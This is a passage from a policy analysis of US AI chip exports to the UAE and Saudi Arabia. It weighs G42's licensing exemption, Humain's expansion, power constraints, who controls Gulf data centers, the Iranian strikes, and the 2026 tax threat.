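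The expiry date is potentially stronger, since it gives the US government a set date to ask for something. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. But Morgan Lewis noted that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. American ownership would give the US government more oversight, but it wouldn't on its own determine which customers G42 accepts. The approval for Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, has no expiry date.

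### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia didn't get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licenses, which the US government can still attach conditions to. Somewhat oddly, the smaller of the two Gulf programs now faces tighter US controls, although G42's history with China caused more of the alarm.

Humain still expanded its Nvidia deal in October 2026, adding 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, that is room for about 29,000 more chips, close to the total approved for Humain in 2025. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf countries, and Just Security doubts that favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last. If Saudi Arabia gets a similar rule,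 Humain's license conditions could disappear, as G42's did.

### The return of remote-access rules

The Nvidia affair pushed Washington back toward controls. According to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the administration issued rules on 16 November 2026 against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers to train AI models. A day earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that planned rules would require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, with the licenses barring remote use by Chinese customers.

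G42's exemption had removed much the same protection four months earlier. It's uncertain whether the new rules restore it for G42. If they don't, a Chinese developer that loses access to a data center in Malaysia would have good reason to try Abu Dhabi next, at least until G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027.

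## Does computing power in the Gulf strengthen or weaken the US position in AI?

Even if none of the Gulf's compute reaches China, the deals could divert chips that US companies would otherwise have used at home, unless those companies lacked the electricity to run them.

### The case for building in the Gulf

SemiAnalysis made the fullest public case for the deals, arguing that they would bring the United States money, electricity and closer allies.

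The financial argument was that Gulf investors could provide cheaper financing for AI data centers, which had become too expensive for even the biggest technology companies to fund alone. Those companies' finance chiefs were also reluctant to make speculative investments, and more than 150 smaller cloud companies had weak credit.

Mowshowitz, in ChinaTalk, doubted that the largest American technology companies were short of cash, and their later spending supports him. They were on course to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AI developers that lack these companies' profits need outside money more. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But Gulf investors can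 fund a data center in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, so the need for their money is a reason to put chips in the Gulf only if they insist on it.

The amount of money involved is also unclear. Mowshowitz put the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at $38 billion in May 2025. The July 2026 rule notice in the Federal Register valued it at over $1 trillion. Direct investment can't plausibly have grown that much in 14 months, so the larger figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of holdings.

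The argument about electricity is stronger. SemiAnalysis thought that American grids were reaching their limits just as the Gulf was offering cheap energy, and that Europe was too slow to help. Mowshowitz agreed that power was the clear benefit to the United States, but thought the country could get it at home by overriding permitting rules and building power plants. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, expected local opposition to prevent that. Cowen would probably have made the deals, but he had very little confidence in anyone's judgment about them.

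The administration put more weight on the alliance. David Sacks said that China would have loved to make the same deals, and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said they would help "lock in" American technology across the region. But SemiAnalysis itself reported that Huawei didn't have enough chips to sell outside China. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, concluded that the Gulf's alternative to the deals was no chips at all, and that Washington could have asked for far more. Supporters can fairly reply that it is better to win customers before Huawei has chips to offer, but that isn't a reason to hurry.

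Buying American chips doesn't commit a country to American AI either. The chips can run Chinese models, many of which are free to download, and Chinese-built infrastructure was still operating in the Gulf in June 2026, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). At the time of the deals, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the UAE's TAMM platform for government services ran on Tencent's cloud, and the Chinese holdings that G42 sold had passed to another investment vehicle under the same national security adviser. The article recommended that Washington make chip sales conditional on cutting such ties. Imposing that condition became harder in July 2026, when G42 stopped needing licenses.

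### Where would the chips have gone?

If the reported Emirati quota of 500,000 chips a year were all GB200s, it would come to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. US companies would get 1 million of these and G42 would get 250,000.

If American sites had enough power for all those chips, and American companies would have bought them, the deal moves all 1.25 million H100-equivalents abroad and gives a fifth of them to G42. If American sites had no spare power, US companies gain 1 million H100-equivalents they couldn't otherwise have used. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these two cases. The table shows the yearly change compared with no deal, in H100-equivalents.

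| Share of the chips that US sites could have powered | Compute owned by US companies | Compute on US soil |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1,000,000 | 0 |
| Half | +375,000 | −625,000 |
| 80 percent | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| All | −250,000 | −1,250,000 |

So American companies end up with more compute unless they could have powered more than 80 percent of the chips at home. But the amount of compute in the United States falls in every case except the first. The same facts can therefore lead someone who cares about who owns the chips to support the deal and someone who cares about where the chips are to oppose it.

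The table leaves out some complications. Nvidia would soon have found other buyers for any chips it didn't sell to the Gulf. Some might have gone to Europe or Japan, in which case the deals would have diverted chips from closer allies. The UAE also promised to fund equally large data centers in the United States, but these would add to any shortage of chips or American power. The promise helps most if the money pays for new power plants.

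### Were chips or electricity scarcer?

In July 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, argued that exports to the UAE would worsen an "already extreme supply shortage for AI chips in the US" and slow construction there. Eastland and King quoted him in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* and noted that the new rule set no cap on sales to approved buyers. In its notice, the government said the exports would not compromise the American buildout. Neither it nor McGuire gave figures. McGuire's argument also holds only if American data centers would have had room and power for the chips.

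Many of the chips bound for the Gulf could probably have been installed in the United States instead. The United States gets power to new data centers faster than almost any other country, partly because developers build their own power plants on site instead of waiting for the grid, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). One site under construction in New Mexico should hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), which is about four years of the entire Emirati quota. Oracle owns the site's chips and OpenAI uses them, and both companies are also G42's partners in Abu Dhabi.

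But the evidence for a power shortage is growing. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, collected much of it in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. In one national survey, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months of 2026. Imports supplied 71 percent of the large transformers the United States needed in 2023, and the White House has since restricted foreign grid equipment. The International Energy Agency estimated that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centers worldwide.

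On balance, McGuire's argument looks right for 2026, because American companies kept finding places to put their chips, but it may not look right in 2028 if more communities refuse data centers. Congress could still ease the problem. In November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

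The exports approved for Gulf companies so far are too small to matter much either way. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain, equivalent to about 175,000 H100s, or about 3 percent of the computing power planned for the New Mexico site.

### Who controls a data center in Abu Dhabi?

If compute is as strategic as Wildeford thinks, it matters who operates a data center, as well as who owns the chips and where they are. The operator can see who is using the chips and can cut off a customer within minutes.

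Microsoft can own and operate chips in Abu Dhabi, but it can't stop the Emirati government from shutting off the power. Brookings points out that a host government may also have the legal authority to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. The more American companies spend in a country, the harder it is for them to leave, which would help the host in a dispute with Washington.

Using that power would badly hurt the UAE, which would lose customers and probably its supply of new chips. Quietly hinting that it might do so, for example during an argument over arms sales, would be less harmful to the UAE and is more likely. Such a hint would be more effective if American companies had no spare capacity at home, so the deals give the UAE the most leverage when the compute they provide is most useful to the United States.

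Washington has much less control over chips that G42 owns and operates than over chips run by an American company. It can order an American company to drop a customer, but with G42 it mostly has to threaten to withhold future chips. Schneider wanted American cloud companies to have an off-switch for any chips sold to the UAE, and thought the Emiratis would have accepted one. It is unclear from the official statements about the campus who could turn the machines off.

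G42 also runs computing sites in Texas and upstate New York, according to SemiAnalysis. The chips there give Abu Dhabi little leverage because they are under US jurisdiction, even though their owner is Emirati.

The effect on the US position also depends on whether the chips train models or run them. Running models works better from a data center near the users, so it makes sense to do it in the Gulf for customers there. Training can happen almost anywhere, and the main reasons to do it in the Gulf are electricity and money. An anonymous Trump administration official told The New York Times in May 2025 that the world's most powerful training site in 2029 might be in the UAE. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, supported more Gulf data centers provided the UAE and Saudi Arabia didn't overtake the US in compute. Neither is close to doing so at the current pace of construction.

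### The Iran war

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes harmed the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of Amazon's services from the Emirati sites were still disrupted in September.

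In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1-gigawatt computing cluster, as a target. The site is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American aircraft. The campus itself seems to have escaped damage, and work continued through the war, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

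In September, six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the campus because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Two of them expected the first phase to go ahead with stronger defenses and the rest to move to several sites around the country, according to 财联社's Chinese account of the story, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses. G42 said construction was on schedule. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new design or what it would cost.

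Spreading out the chips makes it harder for one attack to destroy them all, but gives inspectors more places to visit and the UAE more places to defend. It also weakens the economic case, because cheap energy is worth less if every building needs missile defenses. Brookings doubts that these measures can reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones. No security agreement with Abu Dhabi can remove this risk, which is much lower for data centers in the US.

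### How much is running?

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42's data center company had completed two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts by 8 December 2026. That meets the Emirati ambassador's target for 2026, at least for the buildings, and 200 megawatts is 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. The buildings can't supply compute until chips are installed, so the campus could be running at most 200 megawatts.

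The remaining 96 percent will need a lot of electricity, even by Gulf standards. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now.

Humain is further from its goals. It said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the number the Commerce Department approved for it that day. Its October 2026 expansion covers about 27,000 chips, with the first due by the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. It also plans a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI. Humain says its overall plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule, but most of that capacity is still only planned.

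### A pact and a tax threat

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar and Israel, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). This is some evidence for the alliance argument, since the UAE publicly took the American side. But a common understanding doesn't require the UAE to drop Chinese cloud services, and the first working group from the May 2025 agreement took ten months to meet.

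Five days later Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, saying that China would otherwise "take all of them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he hadn't yet told his own officials and gave no details. The threat is hard to reconcile with the Gulf deals, which invited American companies to build data centers abroad. It also created a new risk for $153 billion of planned data centers in the region, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026).

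A tax like this might keep more chips in the United States, which would help if chips are the scarce input. But it would fall on the American companies that were supposed to get four fifths of the Emirati chips, not on G42 or Humain. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) suggested that the uncertainty could give Gulf companies an edge. If they bought the chips that American companies no longer wanted to install there, the Gulf would have just as much compute and the United States would control less of it.
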